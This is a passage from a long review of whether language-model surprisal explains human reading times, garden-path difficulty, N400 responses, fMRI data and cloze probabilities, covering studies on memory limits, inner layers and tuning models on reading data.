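These numbers are less decisive than they look. A correlation of 0.993 means that two curves have nearly the same shape over training, not that word pairs explain 99 percent of reading behavior. Anything else that peaks after about two billion tokens would produce a similar number. The copies of one model are also far from independent. Michaelov and Levy used plain correlations with reading time, without first removing the effects of word length and frequency, so a model could score well just by giving rare words high surprisals. At their best, neural models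 tracked reading times slightly better than the raw counts did, so the counts may be missing something. Michaelov and Levy suggest neural models may estimate the same statistics more smoothly, or may also pick up which words are related in meaning.

Further support comes from *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026), which compared a word's frequency with its surprisal in context as predictors of gaze duration in eleven languages. Earlier comparisons had taken frequencies from one source and contextual surprisals from another, so a difference between the sources could have distorted the result. Hopton and colleagues took both from the multilingual model mGPT. They had it generate text and estimated each word's frequency from the probabilities the model gave that word at every point in the text. These estimates were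 at least ten times less variable than those from counting occurrences in the same samples. Frequency still predicted gaze duration better than contextual surprisal did.

One of their examples shows why a word's surprisal in context is hard to separate from its frequency. After "The soup was seasoned with", mGPT's surprisal is 2.96 for "salt" and 8.58 for "coriander", a difference of 5.6. Surprisals calculated only from frequencies in a standard word list are 14.62 and 20.10, a difference of 5.5. Context makes both words far more likely, but "coriander" remains harder to predict than "salt" by almost exactly as much as its rarity would suggest. When the frequencies are estimated from mGPT itself, the gap is nearly 12, so the match depends on where the frequencies come from. Hopton and colleagues also measured each predictor's contribution against a baseline that did not include word length.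 Since frequent words tend to be short, some of the contribution attributed to frequency probably comes from length.

### Forgotten context

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can consult every earlier word in its input, even thousands of words back. People lose the exact wording of a sentence almost as soon as they have read it. In 2020 Richard Futrell, Edward Gibson and Levy adapted surprisal theory to allow for this. Their version, lossy-context surprisal, conditions a word's probability on what the reader remembers of the context, *m*, and not on the context itself:

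difficulty of a word = average over *m* of [−log P(word | *m*)]

P(word | *m*) = Σ P(context | *m*) × P(word | context)

The sum runs over all the contexts the reader might have seen, given what they remember. Suppose someone has read "The keys on the table" but, from what they remember, there is a 20 percent chance that the first noun was "key". Suppose also that "is" has a probability of 0.01 after the plural and 0.2 after the singular. With perfect memory, the surprisal of "is" would be 6.6 bits. With the faulty memory, its probability is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.048, so its surprisal is only 4.4 bits and the mistake is easier to overlook. People sometimes accept sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty", and Oh and Linzen report that transformers make this kind of error much less often.

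The theory also covers words that are harder for people than for models. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt. GPT-2's surprisals do not reflect how much people slow down at the main verb of such sentences. Michael Hahn and others reduced the mismatch in 2022 by giving less weight to frequent words, which readers are less likely to retain.

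The difference in memory is clearest when a passage repeats. The second time, models give its words probabilities near 1. People asked to guess the next word do much worse, and readers speed up less than they would if they had remembered the passage word for word. Vaidya and others (2023) made GPT-2's attention to earlier words fade with distance, which brought its predictions on repeated text closer to people's.

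For ordinary text, Oh and Linzen review several studies in which weakening a model's memory improved its fit to reading times. In the crudest test, Tatsuki Kuribayashi and others (2022) gave the model only the last few words. Other researchers kept the whole context but gave recent words more weight. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) examines two of these attempts closely. De Varda and Marelli (2024) improved the fit of GPT-2 by adding a bias toward recent words after training. But they chose the bias's strength to match the reading times, and the best-fitting bias was very weak. Clark and others (2025) applied the same bias throughout training and found no measurable improvement. A different bias, which engineers had designed to help models handle longer texts, did improve the fit. But it works over much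 longer stretches of text than human working memory does, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that the model had come to forget as people do.

Thamma and Heilbron's own result goes against the theory. They trained small transformers, with about 14 million parameters, on texts chosen to resemble what children hear and read, at first 10 million words and later 100 million. In half the models, attention faded with distance for all but the most recent three to seven words. Each pair of models, one with fading memory and one without, started from the same random numbers and was trained on the same text in the same order, so only memory differed. The models with fading memory predicted text better and scored higher on a grammar test, but their surprisals fit reading times worse.

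At this scale, better prediction normally goes with a better fit, so there were two reasons to expect the forgetful models to match readers more closely. In large models, the fit worsens because they predict rare words too well, but Thamma and Heilbron found that this was not the cause here. Limiting memory during training changes what a model learns, whereas most of the successful tests limited it only afterward. That difference may explain the conflicting results, but it also means that making a model forget is not a reliable way to make it predict like a reader.

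When Oh and colleagues cut the Pythia models' context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, surprisal on the rarest fifth of words rose for every model, and more for the larger ones. Larger models therefore get part of their advantage on these words from distant context, which they would lose with a shorter memory. Even with nine tokens, though, they predicted the words better than the smaller models did, because they have also learned more about which words occur close together.

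### Predictions from the inner layers

A transformer has a stack of layers. Each one adjusts a long list of numbers, and after the last layer a final step turns the list into a probability for every possible next word. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, applied that final step early. The technique, called the logit lens, calculates

P(next word at layer *l*) = softmax(LayerNorm(*h*) × *W*)

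where *h* is the list of numbers after layer *l*, LayerNorm rescales it, *W* is the matrix the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary at the output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each layer thus yields a surprisal for every word, as if the model had stopped there. Because inner layers may represent information in a different format from the last one, the researchers also used a "tuned lens", which first translates each layer's numbers into the final format. The translation learns to reproduce the model's own output and uses no human data.

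They tested 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters and 6 to 64 layers. The human data included eye-tracking, self-paced reading and the Maze task, in which people choose which of two words continues the sentence. The table gives the average gain in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000, for each fifth of the layers under the logit lens. Only values in the same row are comparable. "Fillers" are sentences that another experiment used to separate its test items.

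| Data | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 34.8 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 23.1 | 9.8 |
| UCL, gaze duration | 22.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Fillers, gaze duration | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| UCL, self-paced reading | 24.5 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
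| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| Fillers, Maze | 4.7 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 35.9 | 83.2 |

Except on the filler sentences, early layers fit gaze durations and self-paced reading times much better than late ones. On the UCL self-paced data, the first fifth of the layers gave more than 13 times the gain of the last fifth. On the Maze data, late layers fit better than early ones. When Kuribayashi and colleagues scored each model by its best layer, larger models, which usually fit worse, generally fit as well as smaller ones or better.

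The Maze times for Natural Stories were an exception. Larger models fit them worse even at their best layer, so using a model's internal layers does not always make larger models fit as well as smaller ones.

Picking the best layer also favors large models, because they have more layers to pick from. *The Depth of a Prediction* points out that the study chose and scored the best layer on the same data. Luck can't be the whole explanation, since in many of the larger models about 80 percent of the inner layers beat the best final-layer score in the same model family. On Dundee, 78 percent of the layers in the largest OPT model beat that score, but none did in the Pythia model with one billion parameters.

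In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) ran a stricter test on 12 newer models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Their data came from people reading 12 short texts in English as a second language. They chose the best layer on 11 of the texts and tested it on the remaining one. The chosen layer generally beat the final layer, but the improvements were small.

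Kuribayashi and colleagues found mixed results in other languages. They compared gaze durations in 13 languages with five multilingual models. An inner layer fit the data better than the last one in 85 percent of cases, but the best layers tended to come later in the network than in the main English tests. In Turkish, the last fifth of the layers gave five times the gain of the first fifth. When the best layer was used, larger models went from doing worse than smaller ones to doing better in four languages (Finnish, Greek, Russian and Spanish), but they still did worse in several others. One possible reason is that multilingual models work in something close to English in their middle layers, which would make those layers a poor match for readers of other languages.

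### Human-like mind or shallow predictor

Kuribayashi and colleagues also measured what the early layers predict. With depth, a layer's surprisals became less like those of a model that counts word pairs (a correlation of −0.92 between depth and resemblance) and more like the output of the largest OPT model, the best predictor in the study (0.95). This is a reason to doubt that a large model first forms a reader's expectations and then goes beyond them, as the phrase "human-like internally" suggests it does. On Dundee, the best inner layer reduced errors most for long, infrequent words.

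So the layers that best match gaze durations use little context and do not yet predict rare words too well. We would expect this if the eyes respond mainly to frequency and neighboring words, and also if readers forget earlier context. Kuribayashi and colleagues compare the early layers to a limited working memory. The inner-layer result is therefore compatible with the other three explanations, and it shows that the kind of prediction they describe still occurs as an intermediate stage in a large model.

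On this evidence, the early layers are better described as a shallow predictor than as a human-like mind. A model of word pairs has no representation of what a sentence is about, let alone what its writer wanted. *Human-Like Internally* does not rule out something richer in those layers, because its regressions controlled for word length and frequency but not for word pairs. If early-layer surprisal still improved the fit after controlling for word pairs, the layers would have to contain something about readers that word-pair counts lack. *Probing for Reading Times* found that early layers also predict fast eye movements in languages such as Greek and Turkish, and it attributes the match to low-level information about words and structure.

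Readers can also draw on longer context, though. The Maze task forces people to use the sentence so far before they can respond, and the late layers, which use the most context, fit their response times best. *The Depth of a Prediction* reports that a 2026 follow-up by Kuribayashi's group found a similar shift toward later layers where the syntax is difficult. The same person can seem to predict from only the previous word or from much more context, depending on whether the measure captures when the eyes move on or when comprehension is complete.

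Even in ordinary reading, reading times seem to reflect some of this deeper processing. *The Depth of a Prediction* compared words with equal final surprisal in eight English corpora. People spent longer on a word, and on the one after it, when a model's prediction kept changing until late in its layers. Predicting these words probably requires the wider context as well as the neighboring words, so neither frequency nor word pairs would explain the delay. The gain in fit is small, about 2 percent of what surprisal itself contributes, and it varied so much between corpora that the average gain was not statistically significant.

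## Sentences that mislead the reader

Garden-path sentences are rare in news reports and novels, so psycholinguists write their own. These sentences lead the reader into a wrong interpretation that a later word overturns. Language models give that word a higher surprisal, as surprisal theory requires, but the increase is far too small to explain how much people slow down. Researchers disagree about whether the models or the theory is at fault, and some now ask whether any pattern of reading times could count against the theory.

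### One sentence, word by word

One such sentence is "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm despite having asked for beef." After "The girl", "fed" could be the main verb, meaning that she gave food to someone, or it could begin a shortened relative clause, "the girl (who was) fed", meaning that someone gave food to her. Readers prefer the more common main-verb reading, and "the lamb" seems to confirm it, since a girl might well feed a lamb.

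Readers have already taken "fed" as the main verb when they reach "remained", so the new verb doesn't fit, just as it wouldn't in "The girl gave the lamb remained". The only analysis left is that someone served the girl lamb and she stayed calm. Readers must now revise the grammar of the sentence, who fed whom, and whether "lamb" means an animal or meat.

Researchers measure the slowdown by comparing this sentence with "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", in which "who was" removes the ambiguity early. The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on "remained" and the next few words in the ambiguous version. In self-paced reading, it usually peaks one word late, on "relatively", because people often press the key before they have finished processing a word.

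According to surprisal theory, readers slow down at "remained" because the word is improbable, and no separate process of repair is necessary. Suppose a reader who has reached "lamb" gives the correct analysis a probability of 1 in 16, and the other analysis does not allow "remained". The word is then 16 times less probable than in the control sentence, where the correct analysis is certain, so its surprisal is 4 bits higher.

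### A tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown

If that is the whole explanation, surprisal must predict both the existence and the size of the effect. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) found that it predicted a much smaller effect than readers showed, but their two sets of reading times came from only 73 and 224 people, too few to rank types of garden path by difficulty. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, repeated the test with 2,000 people.

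The researchers wrote 24 sets of garden-path sentences. Within each set, three types of ambiguity led to the same critical words, such as "remained relatively calm". Each person read 52 test sentences and 40 ordinary ones from published texts, one word at a time. Nobody saw more than four sentences of the same kind, because people get used to a construction they see repeatedly.

According to surprisal theory, each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time in an easy sentence as in a hard one. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated the number of milliseconds per bit from the ordinary sentences, controlling for each word's length, frequency and position, and then applied that rate to the garden-path sentences. The surprisals came from GPT-2 Small and from an LSTM trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia.

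*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of the calculation. GPT-2's surprisal over "remained" and the next two words is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous sentences than in the controls. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, but people took more than 300 milliseconds longer on the ambiguous sentences.

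The slowdown at the word after "remained" alone was 202 milliseconds, while GPT-2 predicted 7.1 and the LSTM 6.6. "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" slowed people by 150 milliseconds. The mildest type, "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm", slowed them by 64, ten times the prediction. The models predicted no clear difference among the three types. Among sentences of the same type, they accounted for at best about half of the variation that any theory could explain.

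The experiment also included grammatical errors, such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately". These slowed people by 57 milliseconds, less than the two harder garden paths did, even though no analysis can make them grammatical. If only improbability mattered, an impossible word should slow readers at least as much as an unlikely one. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers blamed a typing error or their own memory and moved on.

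There are two possible explanations. Readers' probabilities may differ from the models', so surprisal theory could be right and the models a poor stand-in for people. Alternatively, much of the difficulty may have nothing to do with probability. Many psycholinguists believe that readers keep only one or a few analyses in mind and drop the unlikely ones. At "remained" they would have to rebuild the dropped analysis from their memory of the words, and the time this takes need not depend on how improbable the word was.

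### Looking for better probabilities

Several attempts to make the models' probabilities more like people's have left most of the gap. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022), Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen gave the predictability of a word's grammatical role more weight than the predictability of the word itself. The predicted slowdowns grew but were still far too small.

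A language model may also be harder to mislead than a person, because it can keep considering the rare analysis of "fed". Timkey and colleagues tested this with networks that build explicit grammatical analyses, so they could set how many analyses a network kept, from one to 1,000. Networks that kept between two and ten predicted larger garden-path effects than those that kept hundreds, but the predicted effects were still orders of magnitude too small. The researchers then removed every analysis in which someone fed the girl. Even a network restricted to the wrong analysis, under which "remained" is ungrammatical, gave the word too high a probability to explain the human delay.

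Eye-tracking shows more clearly where surprisal fails. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the same test sentences and compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisals, including some from models with limited memory. They distinguished between times when a reader's eyes moved on from the critical word and times when they jumped back to reread.

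When readers moved on from the critical word without looking back, they had spent 17 milliseconds longer on it than in the control sentence, and GPT-2 predicted 12. When they looked back, they took 313 milliseconds longer to get past the word, and no model predicted more than 29. The ambiguity also made people look back 92 percent more often, while the models predicted an increase of at most 8 percent. Surprisal is therefore about right for uninterrupted reading, and most of the shortfall comes from rereading. *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (2026) supports this. Its statistical model, which treats reading times as a mixture of different kinds of trial, predicts them better than a model that uses GPT-2's surprisals but has no mixture.

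Surprisal alone can't explain why garden-path sentences are so hard to read, even if difficulty rises faster than surprisal does. Timkey and colleagues compared words matched for surprisal in garden-path and ordinary sentences. When a word of 12 to 15 bits made people reread, they took 1,840 milliseconds to get past the following word in garden paths and 802 in ordinary sentences. If reading time rose with surprisal at a fixed rate, even one chosen to favor the theory, the critical word would need about 34 more bits than in the control sentence to produce even the low end of the slowdown seen in people. That would make the word about 17 billion times less probable. Under the model that gave this rate, no word in the test sentences had a surprisal above 25 bits.

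Better language models probably won't help either, since larger and longer-trained ones predicted smaller garden-path effects. This evidence favors the view that rereading reflects repair. But it tests only probabilities from models trained on text, and someone could still build a model with different probabilities.

### Tuning a model on its readers

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, built such a model by adjusting GPT-2's parameters until its surprisals better predicted the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected. In each of 23 rounds, they held back one sentence pair of each type for testing. They trained on pairs that shared neither the ambiguous verb nor the critical words with the test sentences, so the model could not succeed by memorizing particular words.

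The training also penalized changes in the number of milliseconds predicted per bit of surprisal. In early trials without this penalty, tuning lowered the surprisal of the other words, which raised the number of milliseconds per bit and inflated the predicted slowdown.

The table shows how much of the human slowdown GPT-2 Small captured at the word after "remained". The times come from Huang and colleagues. Yoshida and colleagues processed the data differently, so the shares they report before tuning are not exactly comparable with the earlier results.

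| Sentence type | Human slowdown | Captured before tuning | Captured after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained… | 202 ms | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained… | 64 ms | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained… | 150 ms | 15% | 73% |

The tuned model also ranked the three types in the same order as people did, which the original had not. Part of what it learned carried over from one type to another. Tuning only on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained" raised the predicted slowdown for "The girl found the lamb remained" from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds.

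Tuning made the model worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on the Natural Stories texts rose from 53 to 80, which is about 0.6 bits more surprisal per token, and its accuracy on a grammar test fell from 82 to 80 percent. Yet its surprisals fit reading times for ordinary prose better than before on all three corpora the researchers tried. Kiegeland and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they tuned models on ordinary prose.

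A method this flexible might make surprisal reproduce any reading difficulty. To check, Yoshida and colleagues tested it on a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory. People spend longer on "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that the reader must recall "the reporter" from further back to connect it with "attacked". Surprisal theory predicts that people will spend less time on "attacked" in the first sentence, because a reader who has already seen "the senator" has more reason to expect a verb.

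Tuning mostly failed here. The best model captured 22 percent of the effect, and tuning usually worsened the fit to ordinary prose. Scarce data is unlikely to be the whole reason, because models tuned on about as many sentences of a single garden-path type captured between 54 and 73 percent. But the two results are not strictly comparable, because the garden-path tests included the surprisal of the preceding words and this one did not. Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more data would remove the limit.

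Their result shows that the failure of existing models did not disprove surprisal theory. It doesn't show that readers' expectations match the tuned model's probabilities, since the researchers chose those probabilities to fit the reading times.

### Some language model fits any pattern

Cotterell argues that success of this kind was guaranteed in principle. Take any measure of difficulty *d*, whatever its cause, and give each possible next word the probability

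q(word | context) = exp(−*d*(word)) / Σ exp(−*d*(w))

where the sum runs over all the words that could come next. Suppose there are only two, with difficulties of 1 and 3. Then exp(−1) is 0.368 and exp(−3) is 0.050, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The surprisals, in nats, are 0.13 and 2.13. The gap of 2 between the words is preserved, and adding a baseline of 0.87 to each surprisal gives back the original difficulties. The method works for any numbers, provided that there is some limit on how hard it can be to end a sentence. Without further constraints, then, the claim that difficulty follows surprisal under some language model excludes nothing.

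The baseline in this construction may change from one context to the next, but requiring a fixed baseline would not restore the test. A garden-path experiment compares the same word in two contexts and times only that word in each. If "remained" has a difficulty of 1 in the control sentence and 3 in the ambiguous one, a model can match those values by giving the word probabilities of 0.37 and 0.05 and dividing the remaining probability among words that nobody timed.

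Cotterell compares the problem to the slogan "survival of the fittest". If fitness just means reproductive success, the slogan is true by definition. Philosophers of biology answered that fitness is a tendency that depends on an organism's body and surroundings, and biologists can study these before they count its offspring. Surprisal theory similarly needs a way to establish a reader's probabilities before anyone measures reading times.

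In Cotterell's view, researchers relied for two decades on what he calls the corpus assumption, that a good model of the text is also a good model of the reader. It let them estimate the probabilities from text alone, and it gave surprisal theory a risky prediction: the better a model predicts text, the better its surprisals should predict reading difficulty. But the fit gets worse after about two billion tokens of training, so Cotterell considers the assumption refuted and the theory without a foundation. The evidence is more mixed than he suggests, because Chinese models kept fitting reading times for a detective novel better as they grew larger. He also concedes that a corpus of conversation might succeed where web text failed.

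Cotterell anticipates a reply from bounded rationality, the idea that people reason as well as their limited resources allow. According to this reply, the corpus assumption is reasonable because a reader who wants to predict well should match the statistics of what they read, and the fit declines only because human memory and attention are limited. Cotterell welcomes this reply because it bases the probabilities on something other than reading times. But defenders must specify the limits in advance and on separate evidence, or they could explain any misfit by inventing another limit. He argues that memory-limited surprisal is only a partial solution, because even when researchers derive the forgetting from general principles, they still take the word probabilities from GPT-2.

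Another reply is that scientists always test a theory together with auxiliary hypotheses. Newton's *F* = *ma* also excludes nothing if a force is whatever makes the equation true. It gains content from separate laws, such as the law of gravitation, that specify the forces. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, inferred that another planet existed, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which nobody found. Cotterell thinks that recent work on surprisal, including the tuning of models on reading times, looks more like the search for Vulcan.

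That is somewhat unfair to Yoshida and colleagues. This defense of Newton requires new predictions, and their model predicted reading times for sentences, constructions and whole corpora outside its training data. They also share Cotterell's worry that the theory may be unfalsifiable in practice, and they propose two remedies. Researchers could accept only models trained on natural text, perhaps in the amounts a person encounters. Or they could require evidence from the brain that readers keep the competing analyses in mind, which would put surprisal theory in direct conflict with the idea that readers rebuild a discarded analysis.

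### Fit as evidence of a shared mind

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to choosing models by how well they predict human data. A researcher who tries dozens of models and keeps the best one can't explain why it fits, because the architecture, the training text or the size could each be the reason. When larger models fit worse, researchers often limit the models' memory until the fit recovers. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think researchers should first ask what the decline reveals about surprisal itself.

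Their most awkward example is the Natural Stories Corpus. In May 2025 its maintainers announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were misaligned by one word. More than 120 papers had cited the corpus, and surprisal had seemed to predict its reading times well. The maintainers advised researchers to rerun their analyses. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this advice misses the point, because a measure of the effort spent on one word should not have predicted the reading times for its neighbor so well. The error does less damage to the finding that larger models fit reading times less well, which also appears in other corpora. A hard word also slows reading of the next one, so a real relationship could survive a shift of one word. Still, the error shows how little a good fit can reveal about the process behind the reading times.

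A model's fit to reading times is evidence that its probabilities match readers' expectations only to the extent that something other than reading times determined those probabilities. GPT-2 learned its probabilities from text, and the rate for converting its surprisals into milliseconds came from ordinary sentences. Its prediction of 12 of the 17 milliseconds when readers' eyes moved on is therefore better evidence than the 73 percent that the tuned model captured. But GPT-2's surprisals account only for reading that goes smoothly, not for what happens when readers appear to notice that they have misunderstood.

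Readers who notice a problem in a sentence don't always solve it, either. After sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", Huang and colleagues asked questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" People answered correctly only 44 percent of the time, and 37 percent of the time for sentences like "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm". Most answers reflected the wrong analysis, even though people had slowed down at the critical words. As with the girl and the telescope, the delay doesn't show how a given reader understood the sentence.

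## Brain responses and people's own guesses

If larger language models fit reading times worse because their expectations have become less human, they should also fit other measures of human expectation worse. Surprisals from larger models do fit brain scans less well, but they fit the N400 better, and larger models' predictions are closer to the words people supply when asked to continue a sentence.

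### The N400

The N400 is the brain's electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Researchers record it with electrodes on the scalp. Kutas and Hillyard first reported it in 1980, when they compared sentences like "He takes his coffee with cream and sugar" with versions that ended in "dog". Every word produces an N400, but "dog" produces a larger one than "sugar".

In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues review what affects the size of the N400. In earlier studies, the more people who would have finished a sentence with a given word, the smaller the N400 it produced, with a correlation of −0.9 or stronger. An unlikely word produces an N400 of similar size whether or not readers strongly expected a different word. For example, in "The bill was due at the end of the hour", readers strongly expect "month" instead of "hour", whereas "He kicked himself when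 he realized that he forgot the key" could have ended in many ways. The N400 is also smaller if the word is related to the expected one. After "He liked lemon and sugar in his", where people expect "tea", "coffee" produces a smaller N400 than "dog".

Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues tested whether the N400 depends on prediction or, as some researchers had concluded from such results, on how similar a word's meaning is to the context. They recorded the N400 while people read sentences whose last words varied in predictability, plausibility and relatedness to the expected word. GPT-3's surprisal explained the size of the response better than plausibility ratings, people's own completions or two measures of similarity in meaning. Predictability alone could account for effects that had seemed to need separate explanations.

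*Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) tested whether better models fit the N400 better, which the previous study didn't do. It used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, and compared their surprisals with N400 data from nine published studies and with four sets of reading times.

The fit to reading times followed the familiar pattern, rising until about two billion training tokens and then falling. The fit to the N400, however, was poor and did not change over the first two billion tokens. After that, larger models and models trained longer fit better (p ≤ 0.0001 for each), and larger models gained more from the extra training.

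Michaelov and Bergen also compared these changes with the models' scores on language tests. Up to two billion tokens, the models mostly improved at simple next-word prediction. Later they became increasingly good at producing text that made sense. They therefore suggest that reading times reflect surface statistics, as Michaelov and Levy's n-gram account also holds, while the N400 depends more on meaning. If so, the same training that makes a model worse at predicting readers' eye movements makes it better at predicting their N400 responses. Michaelov and Bergen presented the work as a conference poster, and their abstract reports which effects were significant but not how large they were.

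An earlier study supports the N400 result. In *Revenge of the Fallen?*, Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared Pythia, a transformer, with RWKV and Mamba, two newer designs that compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of keeping every word available. Larger models fit the N400 significantly better in four of six data sets. At equal size, the newer designs generally did at least as well as Pythia, so the trend isn't limited to transformers.

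However, the N400 may reflect quite a shallow kind of meaning. *Strong Prediction* describes a 1984 experiment in which "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" produced equally small N400s at the last word, while sentences ending in "vehicle" produced larger ones. The response depended on whether robins and birds go together, not on whether the sentence was true. A 2010 study did find a slightly smaller N400 at the end of "Farmers often grow crops" than of "Farmers rarely grow crops". A model that matches the N400 therefore captures readers' sense of which words belong together, and perhaps a little of their sense of what is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily capture what the writer is asserting, let alone why.

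### Surprisal and brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. These changes lag several seconds behind the activity, and a scanner may take only one image every two seconds, while a listener hears several words in that time. To predict the scans from surprisal, researchers spread each word's surprisal over the seconds that follow, in the shape of a typical blood response, and add the overlapping contributions.

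Lin and Schuler (2026), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, compared fMRI data with surprisal from the 17 models that Oh and Schuler had earlier compared with reading times. One data set came from 78 people who listened to a recording of the Natural Stories. It is separate from the misaligned reading times for the same stories. The other data set came from two experiments, with eight and six participants, in which people read short passages one sentence at a time. This second data set had only one response per sentence, so Lin and Schuler compared each response with the surprisal of the sentence's last word.

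Larger models fit both data sets worse (p < 0.01 for the stories and p < 0.05 for the passages). An earlier study of the same stories found no trend, but it used fewer models. Lin and Schuler conclude that the reversal is not specific to measures of time, and they suspect it has the same cause as the reversal in reading times.

The result is stronger for the stories, where the decline remained significant when the researchers averaged the responses across participants. For the passages, it did not. Their printed formula for the blood response has it peaking less than a second after a word, which is far too early. This may be only a misprint, and it can't account for the result on its own, because the decline for the stories also appeared in a simpler analysis that paired each scan with the word heard about four seconds earlier.

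The regressions did not control for word frequency, which is a more serious weakness. If frequent words produce a different brain response regardless of context, models whose surprisals follow frequency closely have an advantage, and this may help smaller models more than larger ones. In reading-time research, the reversal persisted after researchers controlled for frequency, so it may well persist here too, but Lin and Schuler did not test that.

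### Predicting the brain from internal vectors

Most studies that compare language models with brain scans don't use surprisal at all, and they have usually found that larger models do better. In these studies, called encoding studies, researchers take the list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word and its context inside one of the model's layers. For each small volume of the brain (a voxel), a regression learns how to combine those numbers:

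predicted activity = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the numbers in the vector, often thousands of them, and the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are fitted to that voxel. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on text that was not used to fit the weights.

A surprisal regression, by contrast, uses only one number per word. When people hear that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, a large model's surprisal for "Tupelo" may be too low to reflect most listeners' surprise. But the model's vector for the word may also encode that Tupelo is a city and that the passage is about a singer, and a regression on that vector can use this information to predict brain activity in someone who is thinking about cities or singers. The two methods disagree partly because the same model can be a good guide to what people are hearing about even when it predicts their surprise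 poorly.

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello et al., 2023) found that vectors from larger models predicted brain activity about 15 percent better than those from smaller ones. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) compared 28 models and found that those that predicted text better, as measured by perplexity, also predicted brain activity better.

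More recent work suggests that the improvement levels off early. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, tested LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on scans of nine people listening to spoken stories. They used each model's best layer and gave the model at most 20 words of context. A score of 1 means that a model predicted the scans as well as the researchers estimated a perfect model could. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion model scored 0.92 and the 14-billion model did equally well, while the 1.5-billion model scored 0.07 lower. The 7-billion model scored slightly lower than the 3-billion and 14-billion models, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that difference was significant. The other two families showed the same pattern.

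Oota and colleagues also compressed the models, for example by storing their parameters less precisely. Compression tended to make the models worse at handling grammar and the connections between sentences, but most methods barely changed how well the vectors predicted brain activity. Setting half of the 3-billion Qwen model's weights to zero lowered its score only from 0.92 to 0.91. Conversely, models with about a billion parameters kept much of their performance on language tests but predicted brain activity less well. So a good score in an encoding study doesn't show that a model has the linguistic abilities of the people in the scanner.

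Part of the benefit of size may also come from the method, because larger models usually have longer vectors, which give the regression more numbers to combine. Kuribayashi and colleagues raise this problem in their work on inner layers and consider encoding and surprisal results not comparable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that compared trained models with untrained ones whose vectors were equally long. Once the researchers accounted for what the untrained models could predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Encoding studies are therefore weak evidence that better prediction of text makes a model more like a human listener.

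### Asking people for the next word

The most direct way to learn what people expect is to ask them. In a cloze task, people read the beginning of a sentence, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and give the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who give it. If 30 out of 100 people answer "hive", the cloze probability of "hive" is 0.3.

Counting people's guesses works well for likely words but not for unlikely ones. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a particular word. With 90 participants, the chance that nobody writes it is 0.999⁹⁰, or 91 percent. For a word one-tenth as likely, it is 99 percent. Both words will usually have a count of zero, even though their surprisals differ by 3.3 bits. Oh and Linzen estimate that telling the two words apart reliably would take many millions of participants.

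A count of zero also implies an infinite surprisal, so researchers have to adjust the counts. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, used

P(word) = (number of people who gave the word + 1) / (number of answers + 200)

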